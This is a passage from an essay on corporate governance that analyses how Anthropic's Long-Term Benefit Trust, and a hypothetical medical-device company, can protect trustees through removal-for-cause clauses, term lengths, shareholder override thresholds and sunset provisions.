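or about 6%. If the people who compile the pool raise the company's share of it to 40%, the chance rises to about 32%. A lottery therefore gives a good deal of power to whoever decides who qualifies.

### Money, later jobs and information

Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time and service. A fixed fee makes sense when nobody can measure results, but it can still compromise a trustee's independence if the board can cut it. Larkfield could set the fee for the trustee's whole term and pay it into the trust in advance.

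A ban on holding Larkfield's shares should also cover options, shares that a spouse owns, and shares in rivals and large suppliers. A trustee of Anthropic with a big holding in Amazon, for example, would gain if Anthropic bought more computing from it. But a total ban is impractical after a stock market listing, because index funds buy the shares of most large companies. Exempting broad funds would do little to weaken a trustee's independence. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund that held $1 million of her retirement savings, she would have $20,000 in Anthropic.

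Gifts are easier to overlook. All five of Anthropic's original trustees had founded or were running nonprofits, and the company's founders have pledged most of their very large fortunes to charity. A trustee with no shares might still hope for a donation to her organisation. Nothing suggests that this hope has influenced anyone, but Larkfield's founder should bar the company and its executives from giving to organisations that trustees run.

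Cooling-off periods apply before and after a trustee serves. Larkfield might exclude anyone who has worked for it or a major investor in the past three years, and bar trustees from taking a job or board seat at Larkfield for two years after they leave. I think the second period matters more, because a trustee who expects a well-paid job at the company next year has a reason to please it now. Much longer bans would drive away people who know the industry.

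Trustees with other full-time jobs cannot study a pump's test records without help. They need a budget, and at least a lawyer and an engineer who report only to them. The trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, provides for corporate trustees, who need direction from individual trustees for some actions. Under this arrangement, a professional firm can handle records and payments while the individual trustees make the decisions that require judgement.

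Trustees also have to hear about trouble in time to act. Anthropic must report certain events to its trust in advance, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Larkfield's trustees would need something more routine, such as direct access to reports of pump failures and a rule against punishing employees who talk to them.

### What the law counts as cause

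A promise of removal only for cause gives trustees little protection unless the trust document specifies the grounds, who can bring a charge, who decides it, how strong the evidence must be and whether the accused trustee can vote in the meantime. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that a trust agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant no harm. A careless removal clause is one way this could happen.

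If the document does not cover these points, the law supplies default rules. Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code lets the founder, a fellow trustee or a beneficiary ask a court to remove a trustee, and the court can also act on its own initiative. It may remove a trustee for

- a serious breach of trust, which can be one flagrant act or a series of smaller ones;
- a lack of cooperation among the trustees that substantially impairs the trust's work;
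- unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries;
- a substantial change of circumstances, or a request from all the main beneficiaries, if removal also fits the trust's purpose and a suitable successor is available.

While the case continues, the court can suspend the trustee or appoint someone else to look after the property.

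Delaware's version, Title 12, section 3327, is looser in one respect, because it does not require a breach of trust to be serious. The Court of Chancery can also remove a trustee who has committed no breach, for reasons such as unfitness or hostility between the trustee and the beneficiaries. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the founder's stated intentions. Larkfield's trust has no beneficiaries to bring a case, so its document should make clear that the enforcer can bring one.

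Of the grounds for removal, failure to cooperate is the most dangerous for Larkfield. Suppose four trustees want to keep the current directors and the fifth repeatedly argues for replacing them. The four could describe her persistence as a failure to cooperate. A judge might well reject that claim, but only after the fifth trustee had defended a lawsuit.

Company directors usually have less protection from removal than this. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders generally need cause to remove a director only when the board has staggered terms, and a company can't use its charter to extend that protection to an ordinary board. In 2015 the Court of Chancery struck down such a provision at VAALCO Energy, an oil company. The founder of a trust has more freedom to limit removal, so Larkfield's trustees can be harder to remove than the directors they elect.

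The staggered-board rule may one day apply to Anthropic. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Unless the charter preserves the trust's power to remove directors without cause, the trustees might then have to wait up to three years to replace a director over a disagreement.

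Section 141(k) also has a gap that matters to a trust, because it reserves the removal vote to the class that elected a director only when the removal is without cause. If one of the trustees' directors committed serious misconduct, the investors could argue that all shareholders should vote on removing him for cause. Larkfield's charter should specify in advance who votes in that case.

The statute does not define cause for removing a director, so courts have had to work out what it means. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a case about a film company, the Court of Chancery held that a director must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them before shareholders vote on removal. The court also held that a planned campaign of harassment could be cause, but that wanting to take control of the company was not.

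### A clause for Larkfield

The founder could use a clause along these lines:

- A trustee may lose the post only for a serious breach of loyalty (including holding a forbidden investment), a conviction for a crime of dishonesty, an incapacity likely to last six months, or absence from three meetings in a row without good reason.
- No vote, opinion or advice on a matter within the trust's purpose is a ground for removal, even if it was mistaken or cost the company money.
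- Only the enforcer or two other trustees may bring a charge. They must do so in writing, and the accused has 30 days to reply.
- Three retired judges from an arbitration institution decide the case. They may remove the trustee only on clear and convincing evidence.
- The accused keeps her vote until the judges decide, unless they suspend her because of a financial conflict or an inability to act. Nobody fills her seat during a suspension.

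"Clear and convincing" evidence shows that a charge is highly probable. In an ordinary civil case, an accuser need only show that the charge is more likely true than not. The higher standard protects trustees against accusations with little evidence, but some real misconduct will go unpunished.

The rule on whether accused trustees can vote matters just as much. Suppose three of the five trustees want to replace Larkfield's directors and two do not. If any charge automatically suspended the accused trustee, the two could accuse two of their opponents and win the vote two to one before anyone heard evidence.

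The first case under this clause concerns a trustee who supports delaying a new pump that would earn Larkfield $2 million a month. She persuades her colleagues to elect directors who favour six more months of testing, at a cost of $12 million. Investors are furious, but they cannot bring a charge, and nobody else has grounds to bring one. She keeps her post even if the tests find nothing wrong.

In the second case, a trustee buys $200,000 of shares in a rival pump maker. The enforcer obtains a brokerage statement and brings a charge. The judges can suspend him at once, because he would gain from any vote that held Larkfield back. They can then remove him for breach of loyalty, even if he argued for the same delay as the first trustee. The clause protects an honest judgement about safety, but not a trustee who stands to profit from it. If he had inherited the shares, removal would seem harsh,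 so the founder might add a 30-day period to sell them.

The third trustee stops attending meetings. The minutes record her absences, but the judges still have to find out the reason for them. If she is recovering from surgery and expects to return in a month, she has a good reason and probably no lasting incapacity. If she has lost interest, they can remove her. The other trustees might also try to make her miss meetings by calling them at short notice while she is travelling, so the trust document should require two weeks' notice and let trustees attend remotely.

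### A vague ground

Now suppose the founder's lawyer adds one more ground for removal, "acting against the company's interests". This would rightly cover a trustee who sets out to damage Larkfield, but it would also make the trustee in the first case easier to remove. Her accusers would need to show only that the delay cost $12 million, which she does not dispute. She could reply that the company's interests include its public benefit. That is a good argument at a public benefit corporation, but she might still lose, and she would have to make it again each time she opposed a profitable product.

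Most trustees would notice the risk of removal well before anyone brought a charge. A trustee with a demanding career elsewhere may decide that one delayed pump is not worth a legal fight, and the company would then get its way without removing anyone.

Grounds such as "damaging the trust's reputation" and "failing to work constructively with management" allow a trustee to be removed for disagreement. A founder can check any proposed ground for this problem by asking whether an accuser could prove it just by showing how the trustee voted.

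### How short terms defeat the protection

A trustee can be replaced without cause when her term ends. Suppose Larkfield's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors by majority vote. If three trustees want to release the new pump and two oppose it, the three can decline to renew the two opponents and elect supporters instead. Within a year, all five trustees would favor the release.

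Even a small risk of non-renewal adds up. If a trustee has a 90% chance of renewal each year, her chance of serving for five years is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

A trustee with a single five-year term could be removed early only on a proven ground. Under annual terms, one trustee in three would lose the post before five years were up, and all of them would know that a difficult vote could affect their next renewal.

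Anthropic's trustees have served one-year terms. Short terms were justifiable in 2023, because Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and few people would commit to an untested job for a decade. Short terms also let an unsuitable trustee leave without a public dispute. But a clause limiting removal to cause would protect these trustees for only months at a time.

The 2026 prospectus does little to clarify the trustees' terms or how they can be removed. On its cover, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and lists their fields of expertise, but gives no term length or grounds for removal. The three-year terms in the filing apply to directors, not trustees. The one-year term is therefore best treated as the 2023 rule, which the company may have changed since. The trust agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, according to loops, and two weeks later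 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque.

### Turnover at Anthropic's trust

Nine people had served as trustees by late October 2026, and five of them had left.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
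| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving |

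The trustees who left do not seem to have been forced out. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar left within nine months, before a one-year term would have expired, so he probably resigned rather than lost a renewal vote. But outsiders often cannot tell a voluntary departure at the end of a term from a refusal to renew, so if a trustee did lose her place over a disagreement, it might look much like these departures. Anthropic could easily fix this by publishing the result of each renewal vote and letting the departing trustee add a statement.

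High turnover also weakens a trust because new trustees need time to learn the company, and a trust that is looking for its own members has less time to look for directors. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October. loops added that the empty seat made a tied board vote more likely, and that the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force.

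Critics worry most about the loss of AI safety expertise. The cover of the registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields. But when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the four trustees' combined experience covered "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". The omission of AI safety supports Mowshowitz's criticism of the trust. Cuéllar, who helped lead a report on frontier AI policy for California, came closer to having this expertise than the other later appointees, but he has since left.

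Anthropic can reasonably want an economist and a national security expert, since AI may cause harm in both areas, and Bernanke is due to contribute to the company's economic research. But I think the critics are right that one of the five trustees should be able to challenge a technical safety report without help. According to Financial Express, the trust is intended to have five members. It had four in October, so it can add a specialist without replacing anyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance, so the choice will come at a harder time.

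### Trustees who are honest and wrong

Suppose Larkfield's trustees sincerely believe that the new pump is dangerous, and they keep electing directors who hold it back. In fact the old pump fails more often, and patients die while they wait for the new one. The trustees have read the evidence, taken advice and gained nothing, so the clause gives no ground for removing them. A court would probably leave them in place too, because it judges a trustee's loyalty and care, not whether she turned out to be right.

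Four trustees can outvote a fifth who is mistaken, but a mistaken majority is much harder to correct. Patients can complain and the enforcer can ask questions, but neither can remove a trustee for poor judgement. Giving investors that power would solve this problem but bring back the original one, because they would also use it against trustees who were right that a profitable pump was unsafe.

Fixed terms help only if someone other than the trustees fills some of the vacancies. Suppose each Larkfield trustee serves a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. If the trustees choose every successor, the mistaken majority can last indefinitely. If an outside body, such as a medical academy, fills every second vacancy, starting with the next one, its appointees will hold three of the five seats after five years. Trustees also don't have to please anyone to keep their posts, because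 their terms are not renewable.

Anthropic's one-year terms have almost the opposite effect. The trustees can quickly drop a colleague who makes poor decisions, or one who is right but inconvenient. No outsider regularly corrects a majority that chooses its own successors, and the main remedy is a supermajority vote of shareholders, who have a financial interest in the result.

I would choose the single five-year terms for Larkfield. Shorter terms would allow mistakes to be corrected sooner, which matters because five years is a long time for patients to wait for a better pump, and an even more serious delay in a field that changes as fast as AI. But shorter terms would also let an academy under the company's influence take over the trust sooner, and the founder cannot know in advance which problem she will face.

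## Who can overrule, amend or abolish the trust

Larkfield's honest but mistaken trustees would keep their posts because they can be removed only for cause, so somebody needs another way to stop them. Trustees can also deadlock or come under a government's influence, and the trust agreement may contain a drafting error that nobody notices for ten years. Founders deal with these risks through an override, a procedure that lets people outside the trust change its terms, take away its share or dissolve it without the trustees' consent.

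Investors also want an override, since few would pay full price for a company if nobody could ever regain control of its board. Even if the founder provides no override, some public authority can usually overrule the trust. A court can redirect a trust whose purpose has become unlawful, and the Federal Reserve Board could have ended AIG's trust early by withdrawing its emergency authority.

A trust's strength depends on how large a vote is needed to abolish it and on who may vote. If holders of 51% of Larkfield's shares could abolish the trust, the trustees would last only until they seriously annoyed the investors, but a 99% threshold would leave them accountable to practically nobody.

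### How many votes can block a change

Suppose holders of at least 85% of the votes can change Larkfield's trust. Opponents can block a change if they hold more than

100% − 85% = 15%.

At a threshold of 75%, they need more than 25%.

Suppose a venture fund owns 30 million of Larkfield's 100 million ordinary shares, the founder 20 million, employees 10 million and the public 40 million. If a change needs 75% of the votes, the fund can block one alone but the founder cannot. At 85%, she can too. The higher threshold protects the trust from investors as long as the founder supports the trust. If she joins the fund and the public against it, they have 90% of the votes and can abolish it over the employees' objections.

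Shareholders who don't vote also protect the trust, provided the threshold is a percentage of all votes that exist, not just of votes cast. If half of Larkfield's public shareholders don't vote, everyone else together has only 80% of the votes, which meets a 75% threshold but not an 85% one.

Non-voting shares reduce the number of votes needed to abolish the trust or to block a change. If the fund's 30 million shares carry no votes, 70 million votes remain, and 85% of them is 59.5 million, so people who own less than 60% of the company can abolish the trust. Blocking a change takes only a little over 10.5 million votes. The founder's 20 million shares are now 28.6% of the votes, so she can block a change at either threshold.

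### The "failsafe" of 2023

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change Anthropic's trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" and wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, but they gave no percentages.

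The time limit on the directors' route makes sense because trustees who had elected most of the directors could otherwise have asked them to approve more powers for the trustees.

A shareholder override needs careful drafting, because Delaware law gives the trust a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm the Class T share's rights. Lawyers can avoid this vote by writing into the share's terms that it converts to ordinary stock if the other shareholders vote for it. They can also put the override in the trust agreement, which determines who the trustees are and what they may do with the share. Morley and colleagues reported that Anthropic used the same amendment procedures in its charter, the trust agreement and its main contracts with the trust.

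### The argument that the trust may be powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that Anthropic's trust might have no real power. A supermajority of shareholders could overrule it, but Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority required. If the threshold was low, or a few like-minded investors held most of the votes, the trustees could lose their power as soon as they did something shareholders disliked. Trustees who knew of this threat could also give way before any vote.

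He also argued that Anthropic often cited the trust as evidence of its good intentions and could easily have published a percentage. He could hardly imagine why it had not, unless the terms would make the company look bad. He accepted that others might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, but he demanded that Anthropic publish the agreement, or at least let an auditor read it and report.

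Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors or count towards a supermajority. Anthropic's largest suppliers therefore could not vote to abolish the trust. The Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, had no votes either. But excluding these shareholders gave the remaining voters more power, and outsiders did not know who those voters were. Some Series C shares had votes and others did not, and Stein-Perlman could not work out which investors held which.

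One commenter doubted that the formal rules mattered much. He argued that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions in a company that might pause its work for months, so they probably had more power in practice than the trust. Another replied that they may have thought a pause unlikely, and that venture investors often accept a real chance of losing everything. The reply seems right to me about the investment. Amazon and Google do have influence, but it comes from their contracts to supply computing, and a higher voting threshold would not reduce it.

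### The percentages in the certificate

The thresholds became known in 2024 through Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference work that uses an AI model to check its entries against documents, summarises them. At first, a change needed either 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own Class T stock, or majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock.

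The general threshold later rose to 85%. Under the alternative route, according to Longterm Wiki, holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock then had to agree, apparently together with another group of shareholders. The certificate, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, started the 85% rule one year after the trust's power over the board was due to reach its full extent. Longterm Wiki's entries give both November 2024 and November 2025 as the date of the rise. The later date fits better, because Israel had told TIME that the trust would gain its third director in November 2024.

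Once Stein-Perlman learned the thresholds, he tentatively judged them very reasonable. They also weaken his argument from secrecy, because the number Anthropic had kept quiet about was fairly demanding. The alternative route gives his original worry more support, because in the early period the founders and the preferred investors could apparently have changed the trust with a bare majority of each group's stock. That rule protects a trust from investors who act alone, but not from founders and investors who act together.

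Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, and loops found no shareholder override in the new version. The Class T share could still convert into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override, loops concluded, had to be in the trust agreement, so the 85% rule from the older certificate may no longer exist in the same form.

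### What the listing added

Anthropic made the trust agreement public on 26 October 2026, three years after setting up the trust. The agreement was among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This met Stein-Perlman's main demand, but loops had also wanted to see a separate "Voting Agreement", which might have obliged the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement. A private company's voting agreement usually ends when the company lists, so this one may no longer matter.

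The listing also added two new groups of votes, the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) limits Class E to "certain limited matters" without listing them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as "specified protections". In the October version, Anthropic planned to authorise Class E upon completion of the offering, but in November it moved this to immediately before completion, so the class would exist before the company had any public shareholders.

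Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". The cover is consistent with this. The founders' 50.1% is not a supermajority, so they would probably need support from others to overrule the trust, and a change to the trust may well be one of the few matters on which employees vote.

The table sets out the votes that could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

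| Period | Sufficient votes |
|---|---|
| From 2023 | 75% of the eligible votes, or majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock |
| Probably from November 2025 | 85% of the eligible votes, or 75% of the founders' voting common stock with another group's approval |
| After the November 2026 listing | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's summary gives a percentage for the last row, so 85% is best treated as the rule before the listing. His reading also leaves it unclear whether holders of Class A shares must approve a change separately. Such a vote would prevent the founders and employees from acting alone. Without it, public shareholders have no say in whether the trust survives.

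### How the electorate changes the founders' power

If the old thresholds were applied to the new shares, the founders' weight would depend on which shares could vote. The seven founders held about 1.70 billion Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including some held as options, according to figures in Financial Express. That is roughly 13% of the 13.22 billion shares due to exist after the listing, but the founders were expected to have about 22% of the Class A shares, because Amazon, Google and other partners hold Class N.

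| Votes counted | Founders' share | Can they block at 85%? | Can they block at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and N, if N had votes | 13% | No | No |
| Class A only | 22% | Yes | No |
| Class A and F | 61% | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 85% of Class A shares, the founders have a veto because the partners have no votes. The founders might lose that veto, because their share would fall back towards 13% if the partners sold their stock and it all converted into Class A.

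The Class F share would matter much more. If it counted, the founders would start with 61% of the votes and need another 24 points to reach 85%, which is about three-fifths of the votes held by everyone else. The other shareholders could block a change to the trust with a little under two-fifths of their votes, but they could not make one without the founders at any threshold above one half.

This assumes that the founders agree with each other. Popular AI reports that if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly. If Class A holders vote 90% to 10% for a change, the Class F votes divide the same way, so the ordinary shareholders decide the result. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities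 under proxies they cannot revoke, which would give him somewhat more influence in that vote than his own shares do.

### Employees as voters

Employees may protect the trust better than public shareholders would, at least from founders who want to weaken it for commercial reasons. Many presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they would have to explain their votes to one another. But most probably also own shares, so they would gain if a risky product succeeded.

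OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, so they had to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trustees by voting. Rijo describes a rule that discourages dissent a little, because employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. A safety researcher who left for a competitor in protest would therefore lose her vote, while colleagues who disagreed with her and stayed would keep theirs.

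### Getting round the trust without amending it

The founders might not need to change the trust's terms, because a merger could eliminate the trust's share, as at Larkfield. They have a majority in any shareholder vote on a merger, but the board would have to approve it first, so the trust's best protection is the directors it elects. If its three directors opposed the founders' three, the seventh director would decide, and the trust probably cannot choose that director alone.

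Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T stock. The Standard reported that directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if somebody not bound by the mission acquired the stock. The company says it did this "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors' legal duty would outlast the trust, but people with no financial stake would no longer choose most of the directors.

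### Who can take the trustees to court

Shareholders with enough votes can change the trust without showing that the trustees did anything wrong. Someone who enforces the trust can act without a majority, but must persuade a judge that the trustees broke its terms. If a Larkfield trustee takes a bribe to vote for a particular director, for example, the enforcer can sue, and the court can remove the trustee or undo the appointment. If the trustees delay a safe pump for six months in good faith, the enforcer probably has no case, but a large enough shareholder vote could still abolish the trust.

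Under Anthropic's trust agreement, as Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The holding period keeps out speculators who might buy shares just to sue.

Stein-Perlman worried that this was another way for investors to disempower the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such rights were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this but remained somewhat suspicious. I think the reassurance is mostly right, but a right to enforce the trust may also give its holder power over amendments. By default, nobody can modify a Delaware purpose trust over its enforcer's objection, so unless Anthropic's agreement provides otherwise, an enforcer may be able to block a change that others want.

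The trust's purpose could also give investors grounds for a lawsuit. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines "its pursuit of profit" with its mission and the interests of people it affects. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's work asked whether this obliges the trustees to make sure the company earns a profit. A court would probably give the trustees wide discretion, but shareholders could still argue that trustees who backed a very long pause had ignored part of the trust's purpose.

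A lawsuit against trustees who did too little would be harder to bring. The company is unlikely to sue them for failing to restrain it. Experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* also think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Shareholders who care about safety could sue if they owned enough stock. Anthropic could make such a case more likely by also giving a right of enforcement to an outside body with no shares, such as a university or a safety research institute.

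## Expiry dates and renewal votes

Shareholders must organise a large vote to override the trustees. A founder can instead make the trustees' power expire automatically, as Larkfield's trust share might after 15 years.

### Dates, events and ownership levels

The simplest sunset clause sets an expiry date. Groupon, the discount voucher company, listed in 2011 with special voting shares that turned into ordinary ones five years later. Anyone can check whether the date has passed, but the founder has to choose it before she knows how long patients will need the trustees. Larkfield's 15 years might run out just as it starts selling an implanted pump with new dangers.

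Expiry tied to an event can fit the reason for the power more closely than a fixed date. The trust share could expire when Larkfield stops making medical devices, because the promise to patients would then have little left to protect. But people may disagree about whether the event has happened, and some people may be able to prevent it. If a special right ends when the founder stops working for the company, she can preserve the right for decades by keeping a minor job there.

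Founders' special votes often end when the founder's holding falls below a set level, such as 10% of the company. This test doesn't work for trustees, who have no stake in the profits, so Larkfield would have to measure someone else's holding. The trust share might end, for example, if the founder bought back nearly all the ordinary shares, since few outside investors would remain to press her for profit.

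### What happens if nobody acts

The trust can lapse unless shareholders vote to renew it, or continue unless they vote to end it. Suppose either decision needs more than half of Larkfield's 100 million ordinary votes. The venture fund, with 30 million, wants the trust to end. The founder and the employees, with 30 million between them, want to keep it. Half of the public's 40 million votes go unused and the other half split evenly, so each side has 40 million votes, which is short of a majority. With the same shareholder preferences, the trust ends if it lapses by default and survives if it continues by default.

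A trust that lapses unless renewed gets a regular review, but a mistake in the notice of a meeting could end it by accident. A trust that continues by default avoids that risk, but its trustees may never have to justify themselves. Anthropic's trust continues without a renewal vote.

### Who votes on renewal

The 2009 bill let trustees put off their liquidation date, which was a weakness because trustees would nearly always renew their own power. Requiring them to publish their reasons would help a little.

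Ordinary shareholders are a poor choice to vote on renewing Larkfield's trust share, because the bidder who wanted to stop testing the pumps could buy a majority of the ordinary shares just before the vote and then refuse renewal. The trust share would protect patients from a takeover only until a date that every bidder knew in advance. A renewal vote by ordinary shareholders makes sense when a founder holds the special votes, because the shareholders lose money if she runs the company badly.

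A court has no stake in the outcome and is good at weighing evidence, but it needs a legal standard, and "Is the trust still useful?" is not one. The founder could set a narrower test, such as whether the trustees have met regularly and used their votes for the stated purpose, but that would give much of the power to whoever wrote the test. A court might also refuse to rule without a dispute, so the founder would probably need arbitrators.

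A medical regulator would understand the danger to patients better than a judge, and security officials already decide whether defence contractors' voting trusts should continue. But Larkfield needs the regulator's approval for its pumps, and an agency that also controlled the trust's future would have great influence over the company. The regulator's leaders may also change after every election. Larkfield's founder could reduce both problems by requiring two bodies to agree before the trust ends, for example the regulator and a majority of the ordinary shareholders.

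### How Delaware dropped its ten-year limit

Laws requiring voting trusts to expire have a long history. After the railway bankruptcies of the 1890s, bankers such as J. P. Morgan used voting trusts to control reorganised railways for years at a time. Many judges distrusted any arrangement that separated votes from ownership. A 1925 Delaware statute allowed voting trusts but limited them to ten years.

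Shareholders could extend a trust for up to ten more years if they agreed near the end of its term and the trustees consented. The extension bound only those who signed it, so any other investor could withdraw their votes even if a majority renewed.

The limit had a sound purpose, because owners who sign away their votes may not foresee how the company will change, and later investors may face a controlling group that has no reason to listen to them. A forced renewal lets the owners choose again and reveals old agreements. But experienced investors can judge for themselves how long they want to cooperate, and a missed renewal may disrupt a loan or a family settlement that depends on the trust.

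Companies could also easily avoid the limit by using a different legal form, as the Delaware Supreme Court showed in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families controlled Giant Food, a supermarket company, and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, the company created a new class with a single share and issued it to the company's lawyer for $10. The share paid no dividends but elected a fifth director. A member of one family argued that this was a voting trust that would last longer than ten years. The court disagreed because the company had created a new share with its own vote, and no shareholder had transferred any votes to a trustee.

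Larkfield's trust share works in the same way, so it could have lasted indefinitely even under the old statute. Delaware abolished the ten-year limit in 1994. New York still has one, but in the last six months of a trust's life it can be extended by up to ten years, again only for those who sign. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their company law, used to have a similar limit but now lets the parties choose how long a trust lasts. Trusts from the earlier period stay under the old rule unless all their parties agree to change it.

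### What happens to founders' special shares over time

Most of the evidence on expiry dates comes from dual-class companies, which give some shares more votes than others. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the benefits of a founder's control tend to shrink as a company ages, while the drawbacks tend to grow. A founder who understood the company's first product may not understand its later ones. She may also sell most of her shares and still keep control. If her shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, she needs just over 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes.

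A shareholder who controls a company through special votes is unlikely to give them up voluntarily. Suppose she owns 10% of a company that would be worth $50 million more without those votes. Her share of the gain would be $5 million. If she values her control at $8 million, she will keep it, although the other shareholders miss out on $45 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want special votes to end after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them.

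In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tested how the effect of dual-class shares on a company's value changes as the company ages. They matched American dual-class companies that had listed since 1980 with similar single-class companies, and followed both groups after listing. Their main measure, Tobin's Q, compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. On average, the dual-class companies were worth more at first, but the advantage disappeared six to nine years after listing. The gap between the controllers' votes and their share of the equity also tended to widen.

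This evidence supports a review after about a decade, but it does not prove that special votes caused the decline. Founders of fashionable companies can most easily insist on special votes, and a fashionable company's price may fall back whatever its voting rules. The averages also include companies whose founders remained valuable for much longer.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to fixed dates in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) because no general theory explains why control should end after seven years rather than twelve, and because companies mature at different rates. A founder about to lose control may also behave worse, for instance by selling the company while her votes still bring her a special advantage. They prefer sunsets tied to events or to ownership, such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of her stake. These fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's concerns better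 than a date does, though a founder can delay them by staying on.

### How much of this applies to trustees

Trustees who serve fixed terms don't grow old in their posts, so a decline in one person's ability is a weaker reason to end trustee control. They have no financial stake that could shrink, and because they gain nothing from the sale price, Fisch and Solomon's worry about a last-minute sale mostly disappears. But trustees who choose their own successors can become complacent as a group, and they may value the prestige of the role enough to resist ending it.

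The valuation evidence is harder to apply. Tobin's Q would reflect the profit that Larkfield gives up by testing its pumps thoroughly, but not the harm to patients that the testing prevents. If trust-controlled companies became less valuable with age, the trustees might be neglecting the business, or they might be doing what the founder wanted. The research helps estimate what investors will pay, but it cannot determine when a public-purpose trust should end.

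### Why pressure rises near the expiry date

Suppose escaping the trustees' mandate would be worth 100 to Larkfield's investors on the day it ends. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the prospect of escaping in *t* years is worth

100 ÷ 1.1ᵗ

today.

| Years until expiry | Value today |
|---|---|
| 15 | 24 |
| 10 | 39 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 2 | 83 |
| 1 | 91 |

The values are for a trust that is certain to expire. If a vote decides whether the trust is renewed, investors can spend money to change the result. A campaign that cuts the chance of renewal by ten percentage points is worth 3.9 to them with ten years left, but 8.3 with two years left. A campaign that costs 6 is therefore worthwhile only near the expiry date.

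Managers can also wait for the trust to expire. If the trustees' directors refuse to release a pump when the trust has ten years left, the managers have to improve the pump or drop it, but with one year left they can set it aside until the trust expires. As that date nears, the directors may also become more cautious about opposing whoever might soon decide whether they keep their seats.

The calculation assumes the gain stays at 100. If Larkfield and the gain both grew by 10% a year, growth would cancel out the discounting, and the prospect of escaping would be worth the same every year. Pressure would then rise less, although investors who planned to sell within a few years would still care far more about a nearby expiry. This matters for AI companies, whose value can grow much faster than 10% a year.

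### Rolling terms and early votes

One remedy is a rolling term. Larkfield's trust share might always have ten years left, because the renewal body adds another year each year. If the body refuses once and then resumes, the share expires one year sooner. The investors' gain is then ten years away instead of 11, which raises its value from about 35 to about 39. One refusal is worth only 3.5 to them, and they would have to win year after year to end the trust. The disadvantages are that the trustees face a vote every year and that a trust that has clearly failed still lasts for ten years after the first refusal.

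An early vote is simpler. Larkfield could decide in year 10 whether to continue the trust after year 15. A vote against renewal would then be worth 62 to investors instead of 100, and everyone would have five years to prepare. But the trustees would spend those five years with declining authority, and voters would know less about whether patients still needed protection than they would in year 15.

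The rolling term looks better for Larkfield, because no single campaign can defeat it. With a ten-year term, opponents gain little by winning any one vote, but a five-year term would let the company remove bad trustees in half the time.

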